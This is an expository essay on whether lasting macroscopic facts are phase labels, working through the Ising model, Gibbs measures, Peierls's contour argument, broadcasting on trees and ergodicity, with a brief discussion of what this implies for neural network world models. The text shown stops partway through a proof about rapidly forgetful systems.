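# Can lasting macroscopic facts be identified with phase labels, and what would that mean for world models?

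## The question, and the magnet that illustrates it

Which end of a bar magnet is north is a fact that lasts for years. Each atom inside acts as a tiny magnet, and heat jostles it so often that if it turns against its neighbours, it usually turns back almost at once. Every atom responds only to the atoms beside it and to random heat. The magnet's lasting direction comes from very many such responses, with no special rule protecting the magnet as a whole.

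Physicists treat the two directions as two phases, meaning distinct global states that the same local rules allow at the same temperature (the exact definition needs infinitely large systems). A magnet's phase label is the variable that specifies which phase it is in. Hot and cold are two regimes, and the label distinguishes up from down within the cold one. A fact is macroscopic if it depends on very many parts of a system and on no single one. Perhaps all long-lived macroscopic facts are phase labels, as the magnet's direction is. If so, this matters for machines that learn to predict the world, because they gain most from tracking lasting facts.

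### The Ising model

The Ising model is a simplified model of a magnet that keeps only what this argument needs. Wilhelm Lenz introduced it in 1920, and Ernst Ising studied the one-dimensional version in his 1925 thesis. In 1936 Rudolf Peierls used it to prove for the first time that a system of locally interacting units can have a phase transition (Friedli and Velenik, 2017).

Take a grid and put at each site $i$ a spin $\sigma_i$ that is either $+1$ (up) or $-1$ (down). Only neighbouring spins interact. With no outside magnetic field, the energy of a whole configuration is

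$$E = -J\sum_{i \sim j}\sigma_i\sigma_j ,$$

where the sum runs over pairs of neighbours and $J$ is a positive constant, set to 1 from here on. A pair that agrees contributes $-1$ and a pair that disagrees contributes $+1$, so agreement lowers the energy. The Boltzmann distribution then gives the probability of each configuration at temperature $T$ as $e^{-E/T}/Z$, where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. At low temperature small differences in energy matter a great deal. At high temperature they hardly matter, and the far more numerous disordered configurations win by weight of numbers.

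The magnetisation $m$ is the average of all the spins and ranges from $-1$ to $+1$. Flipping every spin at once leaves every product $\sigma_i\sigma_j$ unchanged, so the energy favours neither direction, and the average of $m$ over the Boltzmann distribution is zero at every temperature. But a large cold magnet is almost surely either mostly up or mostly down, each with probability one half, so this average does not describe its typical state. Spontaneous symmetry breaking means that the system settles into one direction even though the energy treats both alike. The online textbook chapter *Phase Transitions* explains that the direction depends entirely on the initial conditions.

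The Boltzmann distribution contains no time, and a question about how long facts last needs some. Glauber (1963), in *Time-Dependent Statistics of the Ising Model*, supplied it by letting each spin change at random through contact with a heat reservoir, at a rate that depends on its neighbours. Holley (1974), in *Recent Results on the Stochastic Ising Model*, describes the result as a simple model of the spins in a piece of iron in a heat bath. In the version that Levin (2010), in *Glauber Dynamics for Ising Model I*, sets out, each step picks one site at random, adds up the neighbouring spins to get a number $S$, and sets the chosen spin to up with probability

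$$\frac{e^{S/T}}{e^{S/T}+e^{-S/T}}$$

and to down otherwise. Run for long enough on a finite grid, these steps produce configurations with the Boltzmann frequencies.

That formula does not include the spin's own old value, so one update erases it. After that, any information at the site about its past must come from its neighbours.

### Nine spins by hand

A three-by-three grid has twelve neighbouring pairs. With all nine spins up, every pair agrees and the energy is $-12$. Flipping the centre spin down makes its four pairs disagree, raises the energy to $-8+4=-4$, and lowers the magnetisation from 1 to 7/9. At $T=1$, this configuration is $e^{8}$, or about 3,000, times less likely than the all-up one.

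Now apply the update rule to the all-up grid. The chance that a chosen spin turns down depends on how many neighbours it has:

| Chosen site | Neighbours, all up | Chance of turning down at T = 1 | At T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 2 | 1.8% | 31% |
| Middle of a side | 3 | 0.25% | 23% |
| Centre | 4 | 0.03% | 17% |

On a large square grid, the boundary between the cold and hot regimes lies at a temperature of about 2.27, so each column represents one regime. At $T=5$ the first update has about a one in four chance of producing a down spin, and the majority soon starts switching between up and down. At $T=1$ the chance is under one per cent, and a down spin rarely lasts. If a corner turns down, its two neighbours are most likely still up at its next update, in which case it turns back up with probability 98%. A side spin next to the down corner is more likely to turn down than before,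 but the chance at each update is still only 12%.

For the whole grid to go from up to down, spins have to flip one after another, at first against these odds. The route with the lowest peak energy goes row by row. The energy starts at $-12$, passes through $-8, -6, -6, -4, -4, -6, -6, -8$, and returns to $-12$ when every spin is down. Every route must reach at least $-4$, because any four down spins on this grid leave at least four neighboring pairs in disagreement. All up and all down therefore have equal energy, with a barrier of 8 units between them. On a grid with side $L$, the row-by-row route climbs $2(L+1)$ units, so a larger magnet has a higher barrier, but the update that erases one spin's value works exactly as before.

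A large magnet keeps the same majority spin direction while the exact arrangement of its spins changes. Friedli and Velenik point out that at any fixed temperature above zero, however low, a large enough grid is much more likely to contain misaligned spins than to be perfectly ordered. In the up phase at $T=1$, a grid of a million spins should have about 300 or 400 down spins, and which spins these are changes all the time.

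### Two claims about lasting facts

The suggestion that lasting facts are phase labels contains two claims that point in opposite directions, and they need separate names.

Claim A: phase labels are long-lived.

Claim B: long-lived macroscopic facts are phase labels.

The magnet is an example of A. *Long-lived memory in sliding spin chains* (Stahl and Lake, 2026) describes ordered phases in general as ones that keep a memory of their initial conditions. It measures this by the memory time, which is the expected time until the magnetisation falls below one half in size, starting with every spin aligned. For the cold magnet, this time grows without limit as the magnet gets larger. Levin's lectures consider a simplified model in which each of $n$ spins interacts equally with all the others. In the cold regime, the number of updates needed to reach equilibrium grows exponentially with $n$, because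 of the bottleneck between positive and negative magnetisation. Without that bottleneck, the number is of order $n \log n$, or about $\log n$ updates per spin, so nearly all the time to equilibrium is spent waiting for the label to equilibrate rather than the details.

How long the magnet's memory lasts depends on its dimension. In a one-dimensional chain, a patch of down spins among up spins has two end points, which can move without adding energy. Stahl and Lake put the chain's memory time at roughly $e^{4J/T}$, whatever its length. In two dimensions the border of a patch is a line, and its energy grows with its length. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local redundancies are necessary for long-lived memories in finite spatial dimensions*, trace the difference to what they call local redundancies, which can be seen in the nine-spin grid. For any small square of four spins, multiplying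 the four products $\sigma_i\sigma_j$ along its sides always gives $+1$, because each spin enters twice. The number of disagreements around a square is therefore even, so a border between up and down can never stop in the middle of the grid. An open chain has no squares and so no such constraint. The chain is not a counterexample to A, because above zero temperature it has only one phase and so no label to keep.

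Claim A must state the range of outside disturbances under which a fact counts as long-lived. An external magnetic field, for example, breaks the symmetry between up and down. Thorngren (2026) notes in *Perturbatively Stable Self-Correcting Classical Memory from Gauge Averaging* that such a field can destroy the magnetisation in a time that does not grow with the size of the magnet, much as degaussing wipes a hard drive.

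Claim B is the more ambitious and the more doubtful of the two. *The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) gives the best general motivation for it, comparing physical processes to the children's game in which a whispered message passes down a line. Let $M_0$ be the original state of a system and $M_1, M_2, \dots$ its later states, each depending only on the one before. The information that $M_n$ carries about $M_0$ can never increase with $n$ or fall below zero, so it must level off. Once it has nearly levelled off, each step must pass on almost all the information that remains. Wentworth shows that perfect transmission requires a deterministic constraint, meaning that some function of $M_n$ must equal some function of $M_{n+1}$ with probability one. The individual spins in a large cold magnet are far from satisfying this constraint, but the majority direction very nearly satisfies it, since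 it is almost certainly the same after one more round of updates.

This explains why few facts last. It doesn't show that the lasting ones are phase labels, and Wentworth's own example of a box of gas suggests otherwise. The lasting facts about the gas are its energy, number of molecules and volume. The first two are conserved, and the walls fix the third. None of them is a label for which of several coexisting phases the gas has settled into.

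Ordinary computer storage raises a different difficulty. A magnetic hard disk fits the Ising picture well, but *Passive memories beyond the Ising model* (Lieu, 2026) explains that the flash memory in a laptop does not. Flash memory stores a bit as the presence or absence of about 30,000 extra electrons on a small metal island surrounded by insulator. The charge is macroscopic in the sense used here, since no single electron matters much, and it stays put when the power is off. But an engineered energy barrier protects it, and there is no lattice whose growth would make the bit safer. A defender of B could reply that such a bit only decays very slowly, and that B concerns facts whose lifetime grows without limit as the system grows. The reply is fair, but it narrows the claim considerably, because many of the lasting facts people care about belong to objects of one fixed size.

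Even the narrowed claim has exceptions. Yin and colleagues cite error-correcting codes that, when treated as physical systems on highly connected networks, keep a memory for exponentially long times even though their equilibrium properties change smoothly with temperature and show no phase transition. Physicists call such trapping glassy. Yin and colleagues also prove that it cannot occur in a large class of models in ordinary space, those without local redundancies. At any fixed temperature above zero, these models reach equilibrium from any starting state in a time at most proportional to their number of sites. So B does not hold for every local rule on every network, but something close to it may hold for systems in two or three dimensions.

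### The claim about predictors

Suppose a neural network is given the spins along the left edge of a large, cold Ising grid and has to predict spins near the right edge. Given the majority direction, spins that far apart are almost independent, so the left edge is useful almost only as evidence about that direction. A network that predicts well will probably learn to represent the majority direction.

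A predictor's world model is the part that represents the state of its environment and how that state changes. A programmer may write it explicitly, or it may form during training without anyone designing it. A belief here means the probability that the network's computation gives to some state of affairs, such as 0.97 for "this magnet is in the up phase", and doesn't imply consciousness. Researchers can sometimes read a belief from the network's outputs. Otherwise they train a probe on its internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A probe is a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum with a threshold. For the magnet, a researcher would record activations on many grids whose direction is known, fit the probe's weights on some of them and test it on the rest. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the direction. Finding out whether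 the network uses that information to predict requires intervening on the activations.

Claim C: the robust high-level beliefs of a good predictor are beliefs about phase-like variables.

"Robust" here means that small changes in the evidence barely move the belief. A phase label has this property because so many parts of the system carry evidence about it. As a rough illustration, each spin in a warmer magnet might match the phase nine times in ten. If we treat the spins as independent, which overstates the evidence, an observer who sees 90 up spins and 10 down has odds of about $9^{80}$ to 1 in favour of the up phase. If one of the up spins is flipped, the odds are still $9^{78}$ to 1. We use "phase-like" more loosely than "phase label" because a language model reads text, which is not a lattice at a fixed temperature. A large part of the question is how loosely "phase-like" can be used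 before it becomes meaningless.

Claim C concerns what a trained network represents, so it does not cover abrupt changes in how a network learns. One such change is grokking, a sudden jump in accuracy on unseen examples long after the network has fitted its training data. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (Truong, 2026) counts grokking among phase-transition phenomena.

Much of C's appeal comes from B. If all lasting facts were phase labels, a predictor that tracked lasting facts would track phase labels even if no one had designed it to. If B is false, C needs separate support, because a network may represent a conserved quantity or a bit of trapped charge just as steadily. C could also be false even if B is true, because a network might predict well from a collection of local cues without any single internal variable that corresponds to the phase.

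## What a phase label is

A finite grid has only one Boltzmann distribution, which gives every configuration a nonzero probability, however cold the grid is. The likely configurations of a finite magnet form two large groups with very unlikely ones in between, but the groups are not strictly separate global states because they belong to the same distribution. To turn them into distinct objects, mathematicians let the grid extend infinitely in every direction.

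The Boltzmann formula does not work for an infinite system, because the energy becomes an infinite sum with no definite value and each configuration has probability zero. Probabilists usually construct a distribution over infinitely many variables by specifying the distribution of every finite group of them. Friedli and Velenik (2017), in *Infinite-Volume Gibbs Measures*, explain why this method also fails for a cold magnet. The local rules do not determine the distribution of even one spin, because the chance that it is up depends on which global state the magnet is in, and the construction was supposed to find those states.

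### Gibbs measures

Roland Dobrushin, Oscar Lanford and David Ruelle solved this problem in the late 1960s by specifying conditional probabilities instead. Dobrushin did so first. Lanford and Ruelle note in *Observables at Infinity and States with Short Range Correlations in Statistical Mechanics* (1969) that they learned of his papers only after finishing their manuscript.

Choose a finite region $\Lambda$ of the infinite grid and suppose that every spin outside it is known. Only the pairs with at least one member in $\Lambda$ can still vary, and there are finitely many of them, so Boltzmann weights make sense again:

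$$P(\sigma_\Lambda \mid \text{spins outside } \Lambda) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i\sim j,\ i \text{ or } j \text{ in } \Lambda}\sigma_i\sigma_j\Big).$$

A Gibbs measure is a probability distribution over configurations of the infinite grid that satisfies this equation for every finite region. For a single site, the equation reduces to the probability in the Glauber update rule.

Peled shows in *Topics in Statistical Physics and Probability Theory* that at least one Gibbs measure exists when each site has finitely many possible values. The definition doesn't guarantee that there is only one. One way to look for a second is to fix every spin outside a large box as up and let the box grow, so that the distribution inside approaches a Gibbs measure, then repeat this with every outside spin down. In the hot regime, the two measures are the same because the influence of the outside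 spins fades with distance, but in the cold regime they differ.

### Peierls's contour argument

Ising found no lasting magnetisation in his one-dimensional chain and guessed that there would be none in higher dimensions either. According to *Origins of the Ising model* (2025), Peierls heard a mathematician make the same claim in a lecture and set out to prove the opposite. His 1936 proof had a flaw, which Robert Griffiths repaired in 1964. *The Peierls argument for higher dimensional Ising models* (Bonati, 2014) gives an elementary modern version.

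Suppose the spins on the border of a square box are held up, and we want to know how likely the centre spin is to be down. We draw a line segment of length one between every two neighbouring spins that point in opposite directions. Because the border spins are all up, these segments join into closed loops, called contours. If the centre spin is down, at least one contour surrounds it.

In every configuration that contains a particular contour of length $l$, we can flip all the spins inside the contour. Pairs wholly inside keep their products because both spins change sign, and pairs wholly outside do not change. Only the $l$ pairs that straddle the contour are affected, and they go from disagreeing to agreeing. This lowers the energy by $2l$, so the new configuration is $e^{2l/T}$ times as likely as the old one. No two old configurations lead to the same new one, so the chance that this contour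 occurs is at most $e^{-2l/T}$.

Each long contour is very unlikely, but there are many of them, so the argument also needs a count. A contour of length $l$ around the centre must cross the horizontal line to the right of the centre, and it can do so at no more than $l/2$ places. From there, each of the remaining $l-1$ segments can go straight on, turn left or turn right. That allows at most $(l/2)\,3^{l-1}$ contours. Adding up over all possible lengths, which are always even, gives

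$$P(\text{centre down}) \le \sum_{l=4,6,8,\dots}\frac{l}{2}\,3^{l-1}e^{-2l/T}.$$

At $T=1$ the terms are 0.0181, 0.0045, 0.0010, 0.0002 and so on, and the total is about 0.02. The sum does not depend on the size of the box, so the bound still holds when the box becomes infinite. The centre is therefore down with probability at most about 0.02 when the outside spins are up and, by symmetry, at least about 0.98 when they are down. The two boundary conditions give two different Gibbs measures with the same local rules at the same temperature.

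The count is a very loose upper bound. At length 4 it gives 54 contours around the centre, when there is only one. Bonati's more careful count lowers the bound on the average share of wrong spins at $T=1$ to about 0.002, and the exact value is about 0.0004. The crude sum stays below one half only up to a temperature of about 1.38, while the true boundary is at 2.27. That is enough to prove that several Gibbs measures exist at low temperatures, but not to find the temperature above which there is only one.

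In a one-dimensional chain the argument fails, because the energy of a patch's border doesn't grow with the patch's length, so the sum over patches diverges. Friedli and Velenik prove that every one-dimensional system of this kind has exactly one Gibbs measure if its parts interact only up to some fixed distance. The same is true if the interaction reaches further but weakens with distance $r$ as $r^{-(2+\epsilon)}$, with $\epsilon > 0$. At $\epsilon = 0$ there are several Gibbs measures at low temperatures.

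### Tail observables and extremal measures

Two Gibbs measures give infinitely many others by mixing. Suppose the toss of a biased coin determines whether a configuration is drawn from the up measure or the down measure. The resulting mixture also satisfies the defining equation, because both measures have the same conditional probabilities. It describes an ordinary up or down magnet when nobody has yet checked which it is, rather than a new kind of magnet.

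A Gibbs measure is extremal if it is not a mixture of two different Gibbs measures. Extremal Gibbs measures correspond exactly to phases, but the definition alone gives no practical way to recognise one. Lanford and Ruelle's main contribution was to address this with observables at infinity, now usually called tail observables. A tail observable is a quantity that keeps its value when any finite number of spins change. An example is whether the average spin over larger and larger boxes approaches a positive number. The value of one spin and the average over a fixed block are not tail observables.

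Tail observables formalize the idea of a fact that depends on very many parts of a system but on no single one. In *Global observables in statistical mechanics*, van de Ven (2025) reaches them in a different way, for classical systems whose parts vary continuously. He starts with sequences of measurements on growing regions and keeps those whose response to any local manipulation goes to zero as the regions grow. These correspond exactly to the bounded tail observables, so the notion does not depend on one particular definition.

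The central theorem is that a Gibbs measure is extremal exactly when every tail observable is constant, meaning that it takes one fixed value with probability one. Peled's lecture notes contain a short proof. Suppose that some tail event $A$, such as "the average spin is positive", has probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. Whether $A$ happens does not depend on the spins in any finite region, so conditioning on $A$ leaves the conditional probabilities there unchanged and gives another Gibbs measure. The same holds for conditioning on $A$ not happening. The original measure is a mixture of these two measures with weights $p$ and $1-p$, so it is not extremal.

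For the other direction, Peled shows that two Gibbs measures are identical if they give every tail event the same probability. So if a measure is a mixture of two different Gibbs measures, some tail event has different probabilities under the two. Its probability under the mixture is then strictly between 0 and 1, so some tail observable is not constant.

Equivalently, a measure is extremal exactly when what happens in one small region becomes independent of what happens far away as the distance grows. A mixture of the up and down phases fails this test, because finding one spin up makes the up phase more likely, which makes a spin a million sites away more likely to be up.

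### The label that the decomposition picks out

Lanford and Ruelle also proved that every Gibbs measure is a mixture of extremal ones in exactly one way:

$$\mu = \int \nu \, d\lambda(\nu),$$

where $\nu$ runs over the extremal Gibbs measures and $\lambda$ gives their weights. For the cold two-dimensional Ising model without an outside field, there are only two extremal measures, $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$, so every Gibbs measure has the form $\lambda\mu^+ + (1-\lambda)\mu^-$ for a single number $\lambda$. The phase label is the variable whose probabilities are these weights. It specifies from which extremal measure a given configuration comes.

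The label is a function of the configuration. To find its value for a configuration drawn from any Gibbs measure, we fix the spins outside a box and compute the conditional distribution inside. Friedli and Velenik show that as the box grows, this distribution converges with probability one to an extremal Gibbs measure, which is the label's value. For the two-dimensional magnet, the sign of the average spin is enough to determine the label. If no outside spins influence the box, the limit is the equal mixture of $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$. This makes precise the statement that a magnet is almost surely mostly up or mostly down, with probability one half each.

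Lanford and Ruelle stop at these pieces because they look for states that differ "far away", beyond local fluctuations. They reject splitting a Gibbs measure further, into single exact configurations, as too fine to be of interest. A single configuration is also not a Gibbs measure at any temperature above zero, since the defining equation requires every spin to have some chance of pointing the other way.

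At equilibrium, Claim B has an exact counterpart that is a theorem. Every tail observable has one fixed value within each phase, so the phase label determines all these values once the temperature and the other settings are given. The energy and particle number in Wentworth's box of gas do not contradict this, because settings such as temperature and pressure fix the energy and the number of particles per unit of volume, up to the choice of phase. But in the theorem, "lasting" means "unaffected by finitely many changes", which does not involve time, so how long an actual magnet keeps its label needs a separate argument.

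A finite patch of spins can't determine the label with certainty either, though it often provides overwhelming evidence. Any pattern in the patch can occur in both phases, because the spins outside it can be typical of either one.

The definition sometimes yields more phases than a physicist would list. Consider a three-dimensional magnet whose outside spins are held up above a horizontal plane and down below it. At low enough temperatures, the border between up and down stays near the plane even in an infinite system. Friedli and Velenik show that the two central spins on either side of the plane almost always point in opposite directions. No mixture of the up and down phases can produce this, because neighbours within either phase usually point the same way. The decomposition must therefore contain other extremal measures, and a label that covers them must also include facts about the border.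 In two dimensions the border wanders too much for this to happen, and the up and down phases are the only ones.

### How strongly single spins reflect the label

*100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice* (Duminil-Copin, 2022) defines the spontaneous magnetisation $m$ as the magnetisation that remains when an outside field shrinks to zero. Bonati stresses that the order matters. A cold magnet keeps a positive magnetisation if the grid becomes infinite before the field shrinks, but the magnetisation is zero if the field shrinks first.

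For the two-dimensional grid there is an exact formula, which Lars Onsager announced in the late 1940s and Chen Ning Yang derived in print in 1952:

$$m = \left(1-\frac{1}{\sinh^4(2J/T)}\right)^{1/8}.$$

It holds below the temperature at which $\sinh(2J/T)=1$, about $2.27J$. Above that, $m$ is zero. At $T=2J$ it gives $m\approx 0.911$.

| Temperature (J = 1) | m | Share of spins against the phase |
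|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.04% |
| 2 | 0.911 | 4.4% |
| 2.2 | 0.785 | 11% |
| 2.26 | 0.613 | 19% |
| Above 2.27 | 0 | no phase to go against |

The average spin is the order parameter. In an infinite grid, it equals exactly $+m$ in the up phase and $-m$ in the down phase, with probability one. As the temperature rises towards 2.27, a single spin becomes a less reliable guide to the phase, but the infinite grid's phase label remains unambiguous. At 2.26, almost a fifth of the spins point against the majority.

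### Labels, regimes and symmetry

Physicists use "phase" for both labels and regimes, which makes the two easy to confuse. Duminil-Copin, for instance, follows common usage when he describes a transition between a paramagnetic phase above a critical temperature and a ferromagnetic phase below it. In the terms used here, those are regimes. Measuring a magnet's temperature is enough to identify its regime but not whether its label is up or down, since both labels occur at the same temperature. As the temperature falls below 2.27, the number of available labels changes from one to two.

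The words "liquid" and "vapour" can either distinguish regimes or serve as phase labels. At normal atmospheric pressure, water is liquid at 50°C and vapour at 150°C. The temperature determines which, so here the words distinguish regimes. At the boiling point, a sealed container could be full of either liquid or vapour at the same temperature and pressure. The words are then phase labels, with density as the order parameter.

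For the magnet, flipping every spin leaves the rules unchanged but turns the up phase $\mu^+$ into the down phase $\mu^-$. Friedli and Velenik define spontaneous symmetry breaking as the case in which a symmetry of the rules changes a Gibbs measure that obeys them. No such symmetry exchanges a dense liquid with a thin vapour, yet the two can coexist, so a phase label does not require a broken symmetry.

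Symmetry makes it easier for phases to coexist. A magnet with no outside field has two phases at every temperature below 2.27, because the symmetry keeps them exactly balanced. Any field, however weak, leaves only one Gibbs measure. Liquid and vapour have no symmetry to balance them, so at each pressure they coexist at only one temperature.

The proofs are also harder without spin-flip symmetry. Friedli and Velenik (2017), in *Pirogov Sinai Theory*, point out that this symmetry was a crucial simplification in Peierls's argument. The argument flips all the spins inside a contour, and the symmetry ensures that the pairs among them keep their energy. Without it, replacing one phase by the other inside a contour also changes the energy of the interior, by an amount that can grow with its area and exceed the gain along the border. Pirogov–Sinai theory extends the contour method to such cases.

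A single label can combine both kinds of coexistence. In the Blume–Capel model, each site can be $+1$, $-1$ or $0$. At low temperatures and suitable settings, a mostly-plus, a mostly-minus and a mostly-zero phase can coexist. Flipping the signs exchanges the plus and minus phases, but no symmetry exchanges either of them with the zero phase. A label can also take many values. Lanford and Ruelle's motivating example was a crystal. The laws governing it favour no place or direction, and its label gives the position and orientation of its lattice.

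### A test on trees

In the examples so far, whenever several Gibbs measures existed, a magnet without outside influence had a label that could be recovered. A model in which a bit spreads through a tree gives evidence that several Gibbs measures can exist without such a label. The root holds a random bit, up or down with equal chance. Each node passes a copy of its bit to each of its two children, and every copy is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. The same model is used in genetics, where the root is an ancestor's trait, the errors are mutations, and the last generation is what biologists can observe.

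*Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model* (Evans, Kenyon and colleagues, 2000) explains that this process is the Ising model on a tree. If the copying error is $\varepsilon$, the two ends of an edge are $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ times as likely to disagree as to agree. Setting this ratio equal to $e^{-2J/T}$ gives the matching temperature. With $J=1$, a copying error of 0.2 corresponds to $T\approx 1.44$.

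At this error rate the tree has several Gibbs measures. Hold all the bits at some distant level up, and work back towards the root. If $r$ is the odds that a vertex is up, given the fixed bits below it, then its parent, which combines evidence from two such children, has odds

$$r' = \left(\frac{0.8\,r+0.2}{0.2\,r+0.8}\right)^2 .$$

Repeating the step from level to level brings the odds down towards about 6.85, but no lower. The root is therefore up with probability at least 0.87, however far away the fixed bits are. By symmetry, holding the distant bits down makes the root down with probability at least 0.87. The two cases give different Gibbs measures with the same local rules, as on the cold square grid.

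Now let the process run freely, without holding anything fixed, and try to guess the root from the bits that actually arrive at level $n$. Each of them has a correlation of $(1-2\varepsilon)^n = 0.6^n$ with the root. Evans and colleagues prove that the information about the root in all $2^n$ of them together is at most the sum of the squares of these correlations:

$$2^n \times 0.6^{2n} = 0.72^n \text{ bits}.$$

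Each generation doubles the number of copies but shrinks the bound on the information in a single copy to 36% of its previous value, so the bound on the total falls. At level 20, more than a million copies together carry at most 0.0014 bits about the root. Another of the paper's bounds implies that even the best possible guess of the root is right less than 53% of the time.

With an error of 0.1, information about the root survives, because $2\times 0.8^2 = 1.28$ is greater than one. The best guess of the root is then right at least 71% of the time at any depth, by a lower bound from the same paper. The binary tree therefore has two thresholds. Several Gibbs measures exist when $1-2\varepsilon > 1/2$, and information about the root survives when $(1-2\varepsilon)^2 > 1/2$.

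| Copying error | Temperature (J = 1) | Gibbs measures | What distant copies reveal about the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.25 | Above 1.82 | One | Nothing in the limit |
| Between about 0.146 and 0.25 | Between 1.13 and 1.82 | Several | Nothing in the limit |
| Below about 0.146 | Below 1.13 | Several | Some information at any depth |

In the middle range, the Gibbs measure the free process produces is extremal. All its tail observables are constant, so its label has only one possible value. It is a separate phase alongside the up and down phases, not a mixture of them. On the square grid, however, leaving the border free gives an equal mixture of the up and down phases, and every sample is enough to identify the phase it came from.

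The tree behaves differently because large patches take very little energy to form. On a square grid, a down patch in an up region has a border whose energy grows with the patch's size. On a tree, a single edge connects an entire branch to the rest, so flipping the whole branch changes the agreement of only one pair. A free sample can therefore contain up and down branches of every size. The all-up level in the calculation above is a possible but very atypical boundary, so we can't use its influence on the root to judge what we could learn from an ordinary set of copies.

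According to Evans and colleagues, Frank Spitzer claimed in 1975 that the free measure on a regular tree is extremal at every temperature. Teturo Kamae published a counterexample in 1977, showing that it is not extremal when errors are rare enough. In 1995, Bleher, Ruiz and Zagrebnov settled whether it is extremal in the range between the two thresholds.

Counting the copies of each value also doesn't always recover the information they carry. For the two-valued process with equal errors in both directions, a majority vote works up to the threshold. But Mossel and Peres, in *Information flow on trees*, describe other copying rules for which the counts at a distant level become independent of the root, while the full arrangement still carries information about it. A sample can therefore contain a label that the obvious order parameter doesn't detect.

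Even when several Gibbs measures exist, a typical sample carries a label only if the measure it comes from is a mixture. The free magnet on the cold square grid is a mixture, but the free tree at an error of 0.2 is not.

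## How long an equilibrium system remembers its phase

A Gibbs measure describes a magnet at a single moment. To test Claim A, that phase labels are long-lived, we also need a rule for how the magnet changes over time. On an infinite grid, we give each site its own clock, which rings at random times, on average once per unit of time. Whenever a clock rings, we apply the Glauber update to its site.

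That update uses the conditional probabilities of a Gibbs measure, so a configuration with distribution $\mu^+$ before an update still has that distribution afterwards. This means $\mu^+$ is stationary, and the up label therefore lasts forever on an infinite cold grid.

Dynamics are ergodic if they converge to the same distribution from every starting state. The cold magnet has two stationary distributions, $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$, so it is not ergodic. It is harder to show that a system with only one Gibbs measure is ergodic, because its long-run behavior might still depend on its starting state in some other way.

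### Forgetting and uniqueness

For the Ising model, a comparison argument rules this out in every dimension. Suppose several copies of the grid run with the same clocks and the same random numbers. Extra up neighbours never make a spin less likely to turn up, so a copy that starts with up spins wherever another copy has them will continue to have up spins wherever the other does. The copy that starts all up therefore stays above all the others, and the copy that starts all down stays below them. The distributions of these two copies converge to $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$. If those are the same measure, every other start must converge to it too. The Ising magnet is therefore ergodic exactly when it has one Gibbs measure.

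The comparison fails when an up neighbour sometimes makes a site more likely to be down. A more general approach uses reversibility, which means that at equilibrium every change happens as often as its reverse. Glauber dynamics has this property. Holley and Stroock (1977), in *In one and two dimensions, every stationary measure for a stochastic Ising model …*, proved that in one and two dimensions every stationary distribution of the dynamics is a Gibbs measure. Jahnel and Köppl (2023), in *On the long-time behaviour of reversible interacting particle systems*, extended this to sites with any finite number of values, to rules that vary from place to place and to interactions that fade quickly enough with distance. They also proved that no distribution can change and then periodically return to its initial form.

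These proofs rely on relative entropy, which measures how far a distribution $\nu$ is from a reference distribution $\mu$:

$$D(\nu\,\|\,\mu)=\sum_x \nu(x)\log\frac{\nu(x)}{\mu(x)}.$$

It is zero only if the two are equal. Let $\mu$ be a Gibbs measure and $\nu$ any stationary distribution, and look at a box of radius $n$ in $d$ dimensions. Updates inside the box lower the relative entropy there at some rate $A_n$. Influences from outside can raise it, but with neighbour-only interactions they act only at the border. Since $\nu$ does not change, the gain must make up for the loss. Bounding what each border site can contribute gives, for some constant $C$,

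$$A_n^2 \le C\,n^{d-1}\,(A_n-A_{n-1}).$$

If $A_n$ were positive for any $n$, dividing by $A_n^2$ and summing over $n$ would show that the sum of $1/n^{d-1}$ is finite. In one dimension that sum is $1+1+1+\dots$, and in two it is $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$. Both grow without limit, so $A_n$ must be zero for every $n$, which is possible only if $\nu$ is a Gibbs measure. In three dimensions the sum $1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots$ is finite, so the argument fails.

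The abstract of Jahnel and Köppl's paper states that a reversible system in one or two dimensions is ergodic if and only if its Gibbs measure is unique. The main theorem in the final version, published in 2025, is narrower. It shows that a system with a unique Gibbs measure has only one stationary distribution and no periodic cycles, but it does not rule out a distribution that keeps changing forever without settling or repeating.

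*Attractor properties for irreversible and reversible interacting particle systems* (Jahnel and Külske, 2019) shows that in three or more dimensions, reversible dynamics can approach only Gibbs measures if the starting distribution looks the same everywhere on the grid. Whether this holds for every starting distribution is still open.

A system that is not reversible can keep a lasting fact even if it has a unique stationary distribution. *Time-periodic behaviour in one- and two-dimensional interacting particle systems* (Jahnel and Köppl, 2024) constructs systems that have only one stationary distribution with the same statistics everywhere, but in which some starting distributions cycle forever. The lasting fact is how far along the cycle the system is, and a list of its stationary distributions would not reveal it.

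These examples need long-range interactions. *On the absence of time-translation symmetry breaking* (Köppl, 2026) sets out the conjecture that short-range systems in one and two dimensions cannot cycle. Mathematicians have proved the conjecture in one dimension for finite-range interactions. Simulations of several short-range models suggest that cycles occur in three dimensions.

### Systems that forget quickly

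None of these results gives a bound on how quickly a system forgets. Marcovici and Taati (2026) give one in *Positive-rate PCA and IPS with stationary Bernoulli measures are rapidly forgetful*, for a special class of systems in any dimension, without assuming reversibility. Their theorem covers both grids whose sites update at random times and probabilistic cellular automata, in which all cells update at once by a local rule with random errors. It assumes that each possible next value of a cell has positive probability, whatever the state of its neighbours, and that the system has a stationary distribution in which all cells are independent and have the same odds, like a grid of coin tosses.

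Under these assumptions, any region of diameter $n$ comes close to the stationary distribution in time proportional to $\log n$, whatever the starting state. More precisely, after time $t$ the probability of any event in the region differs from its stationary value by at most $\alpha e^{-\beta t}n^{d/2}$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants of the system.

For cellular automata the proof is short. Since every outcome has positive probability, we can split each update into two steps. A modified local rule acts first. Then each cell, with some fixed probability $\kappa$, swaps its value for a fresh one drawn from the stationary odds. The swaps reduce the relative entropy in any region by a factor of at least $1-\kappa$. The modified rule also preserves the stationary distribution, so it cannot create relative entropy, but it can carry some in from cells up to a distance $r$ outside the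 region. One update therefore gives

$$D_{\text{region}}(\text{after}) \le (1-\kappa)\,D_{\text{region widened by } r}(\text{before}).$$

Going back $t$ steps widens the region $t$ times. A cell can contribute at most $\log(1/q)$ to the relative entropy, where $q$ is the stationary probability of the rarest value. The relative entropy after $t$ steps is thus at most

$$(1-\kappa)^t\,(n+2rt)^d\,\log(1/q).$$

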